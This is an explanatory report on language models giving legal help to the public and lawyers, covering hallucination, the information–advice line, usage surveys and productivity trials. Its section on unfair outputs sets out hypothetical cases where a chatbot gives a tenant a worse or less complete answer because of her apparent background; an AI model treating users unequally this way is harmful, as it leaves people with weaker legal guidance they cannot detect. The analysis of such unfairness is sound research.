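# Language models in legal work by the public and lawyers: unfair answers and the case for auditing

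## What is legal help from a language model, and when is it unfair?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to whatever people ask it. Members of the public now bring questions about evictions, debts, visas and divorces to general-purpose chatbots built on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawyers also use LLMs for research and drafting, often through products made for legal work. An LLM writes a new answer for each person, so two people with the same legal problem can get different accounts of their rights, whereas a court's leaflet gives every reader the same words.

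Two hypothetical tenants, Claire and Fatima, rented similar apartments in the same invented American state. Each moved out on March 1, left the place clean, and has heard nothing since about her $1,200 deposit. State law gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit or send an itemised list of deductions. If the landlord misses the deadline without good reason, the tenant can claim double. On April 10 both women type the facts into a chatbot and ask what they can do.

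### How a model answers a legal question

An LLM writes its answer one fragment (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, the program adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which fragment follows the ones before it. Developers then train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful. When Claire's question arrives, the model computes which fragments are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question, asked twice, can get different answers.

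The model never looks up the deposit statute during this procedure. It will probably answer "30 days" if its training text had plenty about that state's rule, but if there was little, it may produce some other plausible number just as fluently. Invented content stated as fact is called hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call answering without looking anything up "closed-book". In their example, a model asked for the year of a court decision has probably absorbed the date if the case is famous, but may supply a year that merely sounds right if the case is obscure.

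The "open-book" alternative is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, by keywords or by a numerical representation of meaning, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from both. Legal-specific tools, which are products built on an LLM for legal work and sold mostly to lawyers, usually connect the model to a database of cases and statutes in this way. General-purpose chatbots can often search too, but they search the open web, which can return a forum post about another state's deposit rule along with the statute.

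Retrieval makes language models invent less, but it doesn't stop them, and Magesh and colleagues give reasons specific to law. A passage can match the wording of a question perfectly and still be irrelevant because it comes from the wrong state or decade. Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, once answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Some questions require reading several decisions together, and some have no settled answer in any document. A model may also follow a general rule that was common in its training text even when the retrieved passage contains an exception.

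*OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes a product launched in September 2026 that adds an index of American legal sources and a set of instructions for legal analysis to OpenAI's existing model GPT-6 Astra. On 200 legal research questions, the model passed the correctness check 38.7% of the time with ordinary web search and 54% of the time with the index and instructions. The underlying model was the same, so the gain came from these additions, but the model still failed the check on nearly half of the questions.

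The two kinds of product are converging. In October 2026, Microsoft became the fourth large AI company in five months to offer a legal package, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). The nonprofit Free Law Project has connected its free database of court decisions to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations (Dahlberg, 2026, *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*). But these additions mostly reach professionals. OpenAI opened its legal version first to selected firms, and *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose chatbots as the legal information environment that many laypeople actually have. If Claire's landlord has a lawyer, that lawyer may well be using a better-equipped tool than Claire has.

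### What people ask for

In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) sorted real chatbot conversations by what the user wanted. They used an LLM to label 2,122 English conversations from WildChat-1M, a large public collection of chat logs, of which 1,367 had legal content. The table groups those 1,367 by their main request and gives an invented example of each from the deposit dispute.

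| Main request | Share | How it might look for a tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Rights and options in the user's own situation | 52.1% | Can my landlord keep my deposit? |
| Explanation of a legal idea | 21.4% | What counts as wear and tear? |
| Procedure | 13.2% | How do I file in small claims court? |
| Drafting | 10.0% | Write a letter demanding the money. |
| Review of a document | 1.4% | What does this clause in my lease mean? |
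| Other | 1.9% | Make me a quiz on landlord and tenant law. |

Mohseni and Spanakis deliberately oversampled legal conversations, so their sample cannot show how common legal questions are, but it does give a fair picture of their variety. The first row, which includes judging whether a claim has merit, is larger than all the others combined. In nearly a third of the conversations where people wanted practical guidance, they asked for it only after the opening message, so a chat about something else turned into a legal consultation.

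Lawyers use language models for a different mix of work. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) list legal research, contract review, drafting, case summaries and the analysis of evidence. Lawyers have the training to catch a bad citation, but members of the public often lack it, as Hu and colleagues point out, and tend to describe their problems vaguely or leave facts out.

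### Information, advice and the licence to give it

American courts separate legal information from legal advice. *Legal advice vs. legal information*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), describes information as covering the rules of the court and a person's options, and advice as strategy, or what the person should do to get the best outcome. A desk card from the Illinois Courts summarizes the distinction for court staff as "should versus could". If someone asks how to serve court papers on an opponent, a clerk may describe the three approved methods but may not choose one.

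In the deposit dispute, "landlords in this state have 30 days" is information, while "your landlord is ten days late, so send this letter today and claim $2,400" is advice because it applies the rule to one tenant's facts. Going by the first row of the table, most of what people ask chatbots for is advice.

The distinction between legal information and legal advice serves two purposes. For court staff, it preserves neutrality. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, a retrospective on 25 years of the distinction, traces it to the court's duty of impartiality. For everyone else who is not a lawyer, it protects the client. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes the protections that come with a licence. Lawyers must pass tests of competence and character. They owe clients loyalty and confidentiality, the law protects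 what clients tell them from third parties, and they face discipline and malpractice claims if they fail. A client of an unlicensed adviser has almost none of these protections, and some mistakes, such as a missed deadline in a deportation case, cannot be undone. Most American states therefore prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, which means providing legal services without a licence where the law requires one.

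The restriction has critics, and it also shields lawyers from competition. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers made the complaints that triggered enforcement more often than consumers did, and that most enforcement officials saw few cases of serious injury to consumers in a year.

Escher and colleagues turned 65 court decisions on unlicensed practice into conversations and used them to test 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. By their count, 58.4% of the 26,910 responses contained legal advice, and newer models gave it more often. The researchers wrote the prompts to ask for exactly the help that courts had forbidden, so the figure measures how readily the models advise when pressed and is weak evidence about everyday use. Company policy seems to affect how often models give advice. In 2023 Anthropic's published principles steered its chatbot away from seeming to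 give specific legal advice, while the 2026 version compares the chatbot to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. The company's Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than its older Claude Haiku 4.5, though the two models differ in other ways. Most responses (81%) still suggested a lawyer or a legal aid organisation.

Four practising attorneys then each read ten of the conversations. They found that the chatbots had left out options and failed to ask for relevant facts. For instance, some chatbots never asked about neurological injuries after a car accident. One attorney said clients tend to overlook these injuries because they think of broken bones.

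### The shortage of affordable help

Fatima could take her problem to a lawyer, but few lawyers would find $1,200 worth their time. The United States guarantees a lawyer to people accused of crimes, but there is no such constitutional right in civil court, which handles disputes over housing, debt and family. The standard measure of this gap comes from *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) by the Legal Services Corporation, the country's largest funder of civil legal aid. It found that low-income Americans, defined as those with incomes up to 125% of the federal poverty line, got no help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that had substantially affected their lives.

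That 92% includes problems for which people never sought help. They sought help for only a quarter of their problems, and 46% of those who did not seek it for at least one problem gave cost as a reason. Legal aid organisations also turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them, according to *LSC says $2 billion needed*, the corporation's budget statement of April 2026. The statement still used the 92% as the latest national figure.

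In *2024 justice gap study shows growing unmet legal needs*, the State Bar of California reported that more than 6,000 surveyed residents got no help or too little for 85% of their civil legal problems, the same share as in 2019. The survey covered people of all incomes and included lesser problems, so its figure is not directly comparable with the national one, but it shows that the shortage reaches well beyond the poor. For one in five of the problems that Californians took to lawyers, the lawyers said the case was valid but not financially worthwhile for them to pursue. England and Wales also have a shortage, which Owens and colleagues link in part to a 2012 law that withdrew legal aid from many housing, welfare and family cases.

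For many people, then, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. Supporters of looser licensing rules base much of their case on this. Escher and colleagues reply that "better than nothing" needs evidence, since bad advice can leave a person worse off than no advice. The shortage also makes fairness matter more, because someone whose only adviser is a chatbot has no lawyer to give a second opinion and no easy way to notice that other people are getting better answers.

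### When a wrong answer is also an unfair one

An unfair output is an answer that is worse or less favourable for a person because of something that should make no legal difference. One form is unequal treatment, where the model answers the same legal question differently depending on who seems to be asking. Another is unequal quality, where answers to the questions people actually ask are less accurate or less complete for some groups of users than for others.

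Suppose the model wrongly tells both Claire and Fatima that the landlord has 60 days, and both wait for money they could already be claiming. Neither is treated unfairly compared with the other, because neither fared worse. But if landlords who asked the same question were told the true deadline, tenants as a group would be treated unequally.

Now suppose a model tells Claire that her deadline is 30 days and tells Fatima that hers is 60, although the facts are identical. If the difference was caused by Fatima's name, or by something else in the chat that hinted at her background, this is unequal treatment. One pair of answers can't settle whether it was, because a model's answers vary by chance. But if testers asked the question a hundred times under each name, and the model gave the wrong deadline 5 times for Claire and 25 times for Fatima, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If real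 users with backgrounds like Fatima's also got wrong deadlines more often, the model would be providing unequal quality as well.

In another version, the model correctly tells both women that the deadline has passed and that they can go to small claims court, but it tells only Claire that she may claim double. Claire writes to the landlord demanding $2,400, and Fatima asks for $1,200. A check for false statements would find none in either answer. Yet Fatima's answer is less favourable, and if her apparent background is the reason, she has received unequal treatment, just as she would have if the model had given her the wrong deadline. If the omission recurs across a group, that group also gets unequal quality, because its answers are less complete. Fatima is unlikely to discover the omission, because nothing she read was wrong.

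Some differences between answers are fair. If Fatima had rented across the state line, where no double claim existed, an answer that left out the claim would have been correct. Income can also justify a difference. In 2026 a single person earning $19,950 or less qualifies for the legal aid that the Legal Services Corporation funds, so a referral there helps a tenant who qualifies and wastes the time of one who earns too much. A test for unfairness has to hold such facts constant.

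Answers can also differ in quality when the model treats everyone the same. Suppose Fatima, writing in her third language, forgets to mention when she moved out. Without that important fact, she gets a vaguer answer even if the model ignores everything else about her. A competent adviser would have asked for the date, even if one could call the omission her own, because how well she tells her story doesn't change what the landlord owes. The attorneys in the study by Escher and colleagues complained of this same failure to ask, which will most harm the people who find it hardest to set out their case.

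Average accuracy hides these problems. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 tenants and answers correctly for 95% of the 900 in a majority group but only 60% of the 100 in a minority group. Its overall accuracy is a respectable 91.5%. If its developer raises the majority's rate to 98% and leaves the minority's unchanged, overall accuracy rises to 94.2%, but the gap between the groups widens from 35 points to 38. Hu and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a separate test from accuracy and sound reasoning, and hold that a model can pass the other two and still be unfit for use.

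## How many members of the public take legal problems to chatbots?

Estimates of how many people have asked a chatbot about a legal problem range from about one in six to nearly two in three. Much of the variation arises because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. The most informative survey asked people what they had done about a real dispute. JUSTICE, a UK legal charity, ran it with the Administrative Fairness Lab, which studies administrative justice.

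### People with a real dispute

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used quotas to match the national population by age, gender and ethnicity. In the previous two years, 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help, information or advice about it.

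With a sample of this size, chance could move that figure by about two percentage points either way. Other errors could be larger. Everyone on Prolific is online, which probably pushes the figure up, and quotas for age and gender don't correct for this. But some of the disputes went back to early 2024, when fewer people used chatbots, so the rate for disputes that begin now is probably higher. People also read AI-written legal information without opening a chatbot, because search engines put AI summaries above their results. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 60% of US adults read these summaries.

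Among people with a recent dispute, 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of 55- to 64-year-olds. Disputes were about equally common at every age, so having more disputes does not explain why young people used chatbots more.

The researchers then invited the 233 users to share their conversations, and 77 did. Many were about faulty goods, refunds and late repairs. Others were about housing problems, such as deposits, evictions and rent, or work problems, such as dismissal and discrimination. Some involved family cases, debts, insurance disputes and claims of medical negligence. Legal aid does not cover most of these problems.

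The most common requests were direct questions about rights and options, as in the chat logs that Mohseni and Spanakis sorted. Users also asked what would happen in court. The Law Society Gazette reported that one wanted to know how to address the magistrates. Requests for drafting were also very common. Some people pasted in a complaint and asked for a more forceful or friendlier version, and others had the chatbot write the whole letter. A bailiff had contacted one person about council tax on a home they had already left, and they wanted a script for the phone call.

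Some users already had a lawyer and used the chatbot to understand or check that lawyer's work. One pasted in an email from their own solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Another asked whether they could complain about their solicitor for using Google Maps to verify a building's height. Many also wanted comfort, which may make the answers less reliable. The participants chose which chats to share, and two-thirds of the users shared none, so the collection shows the range of requests better than their proportions.

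### Who the users are, and where else they turn

The chatbot users were younger than the non-users and more likely to be male and to have a job. Only 6% of them, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. They used an average of 3.7 sources of help, such as family, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Even if the 3.7 includes the chatbot, they used more of the other sources. They were less likely to have asked a solicitor for advice (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to a legal helpline or to Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice.

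Nearly all the users had found some other source of help, which complicates the argument that the alternative to a chatbot is no help. But that source was often not a professional one. Two-thirds had not consulted a solicitor, and a relative or a web search may not catch a wrong deadline.

The survey linked chatbot use with less use of solicitors, but it cannot show whether chatbots replaced solicitors. Younger people may have smaller disputes, such as a withheld deposit, that would not justify a solicitor's fee in any case. Or people may have tried a chatbot after failing to find a solicitor they could afford.

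JUSTICE infers that the justice gap may be widening for women, older people and the unemployed, who use chatbots less. In JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), its deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, argues that AI is meeting some unmet need but not helping the most excluded. An online survey would tend to understate this exclusion because it misses people who are not online. But JUSTICE's inference assumes that chatbots help their users. If the replies were often wrong, people who didn't use chatbots may have lost little. The researchers recorded who used a chatbot but did not assess the replies or track how the disputes ended, which they leave for later work.

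Some people avoid chatbots by choice. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who never use chatbots why, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how. Age still matters, though, as about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Because there are so few older users, a chatbot's average accuracy reveals little about the answers older users get.

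### Why American polls report much higher figures

In October 2025 the law firm Kolmogorov Law polled 1,000 American adults who had used AI chatbots and found that 56% had asked one for legal advice, according to KEYT's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution*, a story the firm itself produced. That is more than three times the JUSTICE figure, but the firm counted only chatbot users, while JUSTICE counted only people with a recent dispute, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot.

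Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults for Pew in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, after weighting the answers to match the adult population. If the American figure of 56% applies to these users, roughly 27% of all American adults have asked a chatbot for legal advice (0.56 × 0.49 ≈ 0.27).

The calculation assumes that the law firm's respondents resemble chatbot users in general, but they may not, since the firm's published method doesn't explain how it found them. It also assumes that the two polls defined a user in the same way. The firm accepted anyone who had used a chatbot, while Pew asked whether people "ever use" one, and someone who had tried it once might say no. Finally, the calculation doesn't account for any change in the four months between the polls. Chatbot use has been growing quickly. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use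 AI chatbots* gives 33% for 2024, though Pew worded the question differently that year and asked only people who had heard of chatbots.

Pew's survey gives some reason to think 27% is too high. It did not ask about legal advice, but it found that 42% of chatbot users, or 20% of all adults, ask chatbots for medical advice. Probably no more people have consulted a chatbot about the law than about their health, which would put the share of adults who have asked legal questions at 20% or less. The comparison isn't exact, because a single question years ago might count in the law firm's poll but not in Pew's.

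The 233 users in the JUSTICE survey were 7% of everyone surveyed. That UK figure is still far below the roughly 20% to 27% in the United States, partly because the surveys counted different things. The American poll required no dispute and set no time limit. Claire would count in both surveys if she asked a chatbot about her missing deposit, because that is a dispute, but only in the American poll if she asked it to explain a lease before she signed it.

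Other polls give higher figures. Hollenbeck (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 65% of 1,002 American adults had used a chatbot for legal help by December 2025. The poll was for Rev, a company that sells transcription to law firms. Two months later, Pew found that only 49% of adults used chatbots for anything. Differences in wording could explain a few points of the gap, but Rev's unweighted sample almost certainly contained too many chatbot users, so its 65% is a poor estimate for the country.

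An older example shows how reporting a percentage of a narrower group can make it look more impressive. LexisNexis' *New Survey Identifies How Consumers Would Be Willing to Use Generative AI* describes a poll from March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. It found that 48% of consumers who were aware of generative AI had used it for legal help. Only 57% of those polled were aware of it, so the 48% comes to about 27% of everyone polled. But only about a third of everyone polled had used a generative AI tool at all. These numbers would mean that around four in five early users had used it for legal help, which is hard to believe.

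Some polls ask people what they would do about a legal problem. Stacker's *The AI trust gap* (2026) reports that Kolmogorov Law asked 1,000 American adults in January 2026 about a legal issue they might have, and 42% said they would use AI before contacting a lawyer. British Business Excellence Awards' *Half of Brits would trust AI for legal advice, survey finds* reports that half of UK adults told pollsters for The Legal Director they would turn to AI over a solicitor for legal decisions. Of the people in the UK who actually had a dispute, about a sixth had used a chatbot, and nearly all of those had also used something else.

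| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Reported share | Share of all respondents or adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUSTICE, UK, 2025–26 | People with a dispute in the last two years | Used a chatbot for help with it | 16.3% | 7% |
| Kolmogorov Law, in KEYT, US, 2025 | Chatbot users | Have asked for legal advice | 56% | About 27%, using Pew's figure |
| Rev, in Hollenbeck, US, 2025 | Adults, unweighted | Have used a chatbot for legal help | 65% | 65% |
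| Kolmogorov Law, in Stacker, US, 2026 | Adults | Would use AI before a lawyer | 42% | 42%, hypothetical |
| LexisNexis, US, 2023 | Consumers aware of generative AI | Have used it for legal help | 48% | About 27% |

Most of these sponsors sell to lawyers or to people who need a lawyer, and the findings they publicise tend to suit their business. Kolmogorov Law reported that half of chatbot users would be much more likely to consult a human lawyer if they knew that a court could obtain their chats. Rev advised law firms to adopt secure tools and recommended its own. LEX Reception, which answers telephones for law firms, polled 6,000 people and concluded in *Keep law human* (2026) that the public prefers people. These interests don't make the answers false, but a sponsor chooses the questions and decides which results to put in the headline. JUSTICE also has an interest, since it campaigns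 for access to justice, but it published the counts, so readers can work out other percentages.

### Other countries and the companies' own records

Surveys elsewhere mostly measure attitudes. *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026) includes a survey of 1,000 people and was commissioned by the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. It mainly explores how people might respond to AI over the next 5 to 15 years, using invented scenarios such as an assistant that writes to a landlord without asking the tenant. The survey excluded anyone who had never used a legal service, so it missed some of the people with the greatest unmet need. One expert interviewed for the study called AI "almost the public's first port of call", which goes well beyond what JUSTICE found.

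In an Australian survey, 25% of respondents turned to AI tools such as ChatGPT when looking for legal information, and 48% turned to a search engine, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Australians are getting into legal trouble*. The research appears to come from LawConnect, a company with a legal AI platform. Doraisamy (2026), in *Aussies increasingly using AI for legal advice*, reports that LawConnect received more than 120,000 queries from Australians in its first year, and that almost 22,000 of them were requests for a quote from a lawyer. But one person can send many queries, so the count doesn't show how many people used LawConnect.

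The makers of general-purpose chatbots could in principle answer much of this question from their own records. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026, which the company reduced to about 639,000 by keeping unique users. An automatic classifier labelled roughly 6% of these as seeking personal guidance, meaning advice on what the user should do in their own life, and sorted them into nine subjects. Law was one of the nine but not among the four largest, and the fourth largest had 11% of the guidance conversations. Legal guidance therefore made up less than about 0.7% of the 639,000 conversations.

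That upper limit is low, but many people could still have asked for legal guidance. If every user had 200 conversations a year and asked for legal guidance in one of them, it would make up only 0.5% of conversations. Anthropic also excluded requests for objective information, so "How long does a landlord have to return a deposit?" would not count, while "Should I sue my landlord?" would. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT up to September 2026, but it groups messages by topics, such as writing and technical help, that are too broad for counting legal problems.

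The records are more useful for showing what is at stake. Anthropic's graders rated 94% of the legal guidance questions as high-stakes or higher, the largest share for any subject, according to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026). The percentage depends heavily on how "high-stakes" is defined. A Stanford study of Claude conversations, summarised in Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, also ranked legal and financial guidance as the most critical category, but classed only about a quarter of it as high-stakes. Anthropic also found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, though it did not say how many. It plans to test its models' answers in legal and other high-stakes subjects, with particular attention to people who have nowhere else to go.

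## How many lawyers use language models, and for what?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, about 60% to 85% of American lawyers said they used AI at work, and around half used it routinely. The questions were mostly about "AI" or "generative AI", but the products lawyers named were chatbots and legal tools built on LLMs.

### Why the surveys disagree

The State Bar of Texas (2026), the professional body for the state's lawyers, found that AI use among them rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. The Bar ran both surveys, so the doubling is good evidence of growth.

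8am's *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026) shows a steeper rise. In the yearly reports from 8am, which sells payment and case-management software to law firms, the share of legal professionals using general-purpose tools for work rose from 27% in 2024 to 31% in 2025 and 69% in 2026, and 42% now use legal-specific tools. The 2026 figures come from a survey conducted in September and October 2025. According to LawSites (2026), a legal technology blog, 36% of the respondents were paralegals or office staff, so the 69% includes people who aren't lawyers. A change in the mix of respondents between years could explain part of the jump.

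The highest figure, 83%, comes from Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026). Its sample of 760 included lawyers in companies' legal departments as well as in firms, and company lawyers seem to use AI more often. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), a survey of 506 attorneys, 56% of company lawyers used AI three or more times a week, compared with 47% of lawyers in firms.

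The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which studies legal careers, surveyed 1,302 people who graduated from American law schools in 2022. ABA Journal's *Early-career lawyers lean on AI every day, new NALP study finds* (2026) reported that 48% considered AI an "essential" part of their daily work. This overstates the result, because the 48% includes everyone who used AI "frequently" or "occasionally", according to Mach's article on NALP's parallel Canadian study, *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (2026). Another 30% seldom used AI and 22% never did. Including those who seldom used it, 78% used AI, which is close to Bloomberg Law's figure.

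Another advantage of NALP's survey is that an interest in AI probably had little effect on who replied, because NALP put its AI questions in a long survey about jobs, pay and student debt. Lawyers who use AI are more likely to answer a survey about AI, which raises the reported share. The Texas survey was about AI, so its 62% may be somewhat too high.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
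|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Bar of Texas | 2026 | Texas attorneys | Use AI | 62% |
| 8am | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Over 1,300 legal professionals, including office staff | Use general-purpose tools for work | 69% |
| Law360 | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | Attorneys in law firms | Use AI at least weekly | 70% |
| Bloomberg Law | 2026 | 760 lawyers in firms and companies | Use AI at work | 83% |
| NALP, in Mach | Nov. 2025–Jan. 2026 | 1,302 graduates of 2022 | Use AI frequently or occasionally | 48% |

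Companies that sell legal software run many of the other surveys, and they tend to report higher numbers. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* puts use at 94% among 543 British legal professionals. In mainland China, 406 of the 411 people LexisNexis surveyed used AI, according to Caixin's *律商联讯调研中国内地律师* (2026). *State of AI in Legal* (2026), from the contract software company Ironclad, reports that use fell from 74% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, then rose to 92%. Lawyers are unlikely to have given up AI in 2025, so the samples probably differed. Wording can also inflate a figure. The 69% in LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026) includes people who were only planning to use generative AI.

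### ChatGPT or a legal database

Among the Texas lawyers who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT. Westlaw/CoCounsel, from the publisher Thomson Reuters, was the leading legal-specific product, used by 30%. Legal research was the most common use, at 53%.

These numbers don't measure how many lawyers researched the law in ChatGPT itself. 8am's figures suggest that many use different tools for different tasks. People who used general-purpose tools most often wrote correspondence (58%), did "general research" (58%) and brainstormed (54%), while people who used legal-specific tools most often did legal research (58%). But lawyers can only do this if they have access to both kinds of tool, and many don't. In the Chinese survey, 45% used only general-purpose tools.

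The choice of tool matters most for research, because general-purpose chatbots usually lack a legal database. A database makes invented answers less likely, and it makes answers easier to check because the tool can link each claim to the decision behind it. Lawyers have to verify what they file whichever tool they use, but a lawyer with only ChatGPT has to find each case elsewhere first.

Large firms have the widest choice of AI tools. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports an International Legal Technology Association survey of over 500 firms. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant for office software, ranked first, with 76% of firms using or exploring it. The share was 44% each for Claude and CoCounsel, and 43% for Harvey, a legal-specific tool.

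| Product | Type | Firms with under 50 lawyers | Firms with 700 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | General-purpose | 59% | 88% |
| Claude | General-purpose | 42% | 64% |
| CoCounsel | Legal-specific | 40% | 43% |
| Harvey | Legal-specific | 22% | 84% |

Harvey is nearly four times as common in the largest firms as in small ones, while CoCounsel is about equally common in both. A tenant whose lawyer works in a small practice may therefore face a corporate landlord whose lawyers have better tools. The gap is probably wider for lawyers who practise alone, since this survey covered only firms that had joined a technology association.

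### What lawyers gain: evidence from trials

Controlled trials can measure whether language models make lawyers faster, rather than relying on lawyers' impressions as surveys do. The most detailed trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), gave 127 second- and third-year law students six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as a client email, a legal memo and a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning model" that works through a problem before answering, and two with Vincent AI, a tool for legal work that retrieves legal sources.

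The students were in three groups, and the tools rotated among them. On the first assignment, for example, group A worked without AI, group B used o1-preview and group C used Vincent AI. On the second, group A used Vincent AI and group B worked without AI. Every group worked under every condition, so a tool would not score well just because an unusually able group had used it. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

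LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results from the first version of the paper:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, in five of six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Quality gain, in four of six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 3 | 11 |

The work improved mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments, but the evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools. A supervising lawyer or a client could easily assume that a clearer, more professional memo is also more accurate.

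In the published version, Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments. They define productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes spent, so modest improvements in both produce a large gain. If a student's work is 10% better and takes 25% less time, productivity rises by 47% (1.10 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.47). Productivity also doubles if a student writes an equally mediocre memo in half the time.

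The students timed themselves, so the time savings are less certain. The trial's entry in a public registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), dates from December 2024, about six weeks after the trial ended. Researchers normally register a trial beforehand to show that they did not pick their measures after seeing the data, and this entry came too late to show that. However, two law firms and two law schools paid for the work, and Schwarcz and colleagues accepted free access from the makers of the tools but no money. Both tools are now two years old, and current models are much stronger.

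The quality of work seems to have improved with better models. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

A trial from April 2026 tested whether AI weakens a lawyer's own reasoning. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that about 100 students summarized some legal materials, answered questions on them, wrote a memo applying them to a set of facts and then revised the memo. One of two groups had AI for the summary. Nobody had it for the questions or the first version of the memo, and everybody had it for the revision. According to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, the students who had AI for the summary wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, and they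 still did better when they no longer had AI.

When the students revised their memos with AI, weak memos improved and some strong ones got worse. The researchers suspect that AI replaced careful thinking, perhaps because the students were tired. But part of this pattern would appear without AI. Grades depend partly on luck, so memos with unusually high or low first grades tend to score closer to the average the next time. Since every student used AI for the revision, the trial had no comparison group to separate this effect from real harm from AI.

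Summarising documents is among the most common uses in nearly every survey of lawyers, but it may save little time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting of the text cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality.

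Gains from AI look smaller at work than in experiments. In 8am's survey, the most common estimate among people who used AI was that it saved them one to five hours a week, or roughly 3% to 12% of a 40-hour week. Bloomberg Law also found modest gains. Lawyers spend much of their week on work that AI barely speeds up, such as hearings and calls, and they face worse consequences than a bad grade if they don't check the output.

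### Policies, training and second thoughts

Many lawyers started using AI before their firms had decided how they should use it. In 8am's survey, 69% of respondents used general-purpose AI tools themselves, but only 46% said their firm had adopted them. Fifty-four percent said their firm offered no training in responsible use and planned none, and only 9% said their firm had a written policy and enforced it.

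Larger firms have done more. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports a survey of 5,753 firms by Best Lawyers, which ranks law firms. The share that trained staff on the risks of AI rose from 22% to 63% in a year. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, 95% had clear policies on AI in client work, up from 19% a year earlier. Only 26% of solo practices had them. The jump from 19% to 95% is so large that the question or the sample may have changed. Firms also have a reason to look well run to a company that ranks them. Still, the difference by size fits with 8am's low figures, because 83% of 8am's respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers.

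A lawyer who works alone has little use for a written policy, since there is nobody else to follow it, but still needs training. Law360 found that 34% of attorneys in firms had received no training, down from 45% in 2025.

Law360 also found that firm attorneys had become less enthusiastic about AI. The share who felt positive about it fell from 73% to 51% among those who used it three or more times a week, and from 38% to 16% among those who used it less. Most of those who no longer felt positive seem to have become neutral, and their main worry was incorrect answers. Part of the drop may come from reluctant new users who took up AI under pressure. Frequent users grew from 27% to 47% of firm attorneys, so the share of all firm attorneys who used AI frequently and felt positive about it rose from about 20% to 24%.

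### Small firms and legal aid

People with little money mostly depend on small practices and legal aid, and can rarely choose a lawyer based on the quality of the lawyer's software. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) summarises a survey by Clio, another seller of legal software, in which 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms used AI. More than half of each group had no AI policy. Many of their most common tools were consumer products, which can put clients' confidential information at risk.

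AI could make these lawyers cheaper, but there is little sign of it so far. In Clio's survey, 86% of solo practices said AI had not changed their pricing. Clients who pay by the hour may still get a smaller bill if the work takes less time, but those who pay a fixed fee save only if the lawyer lowers it.

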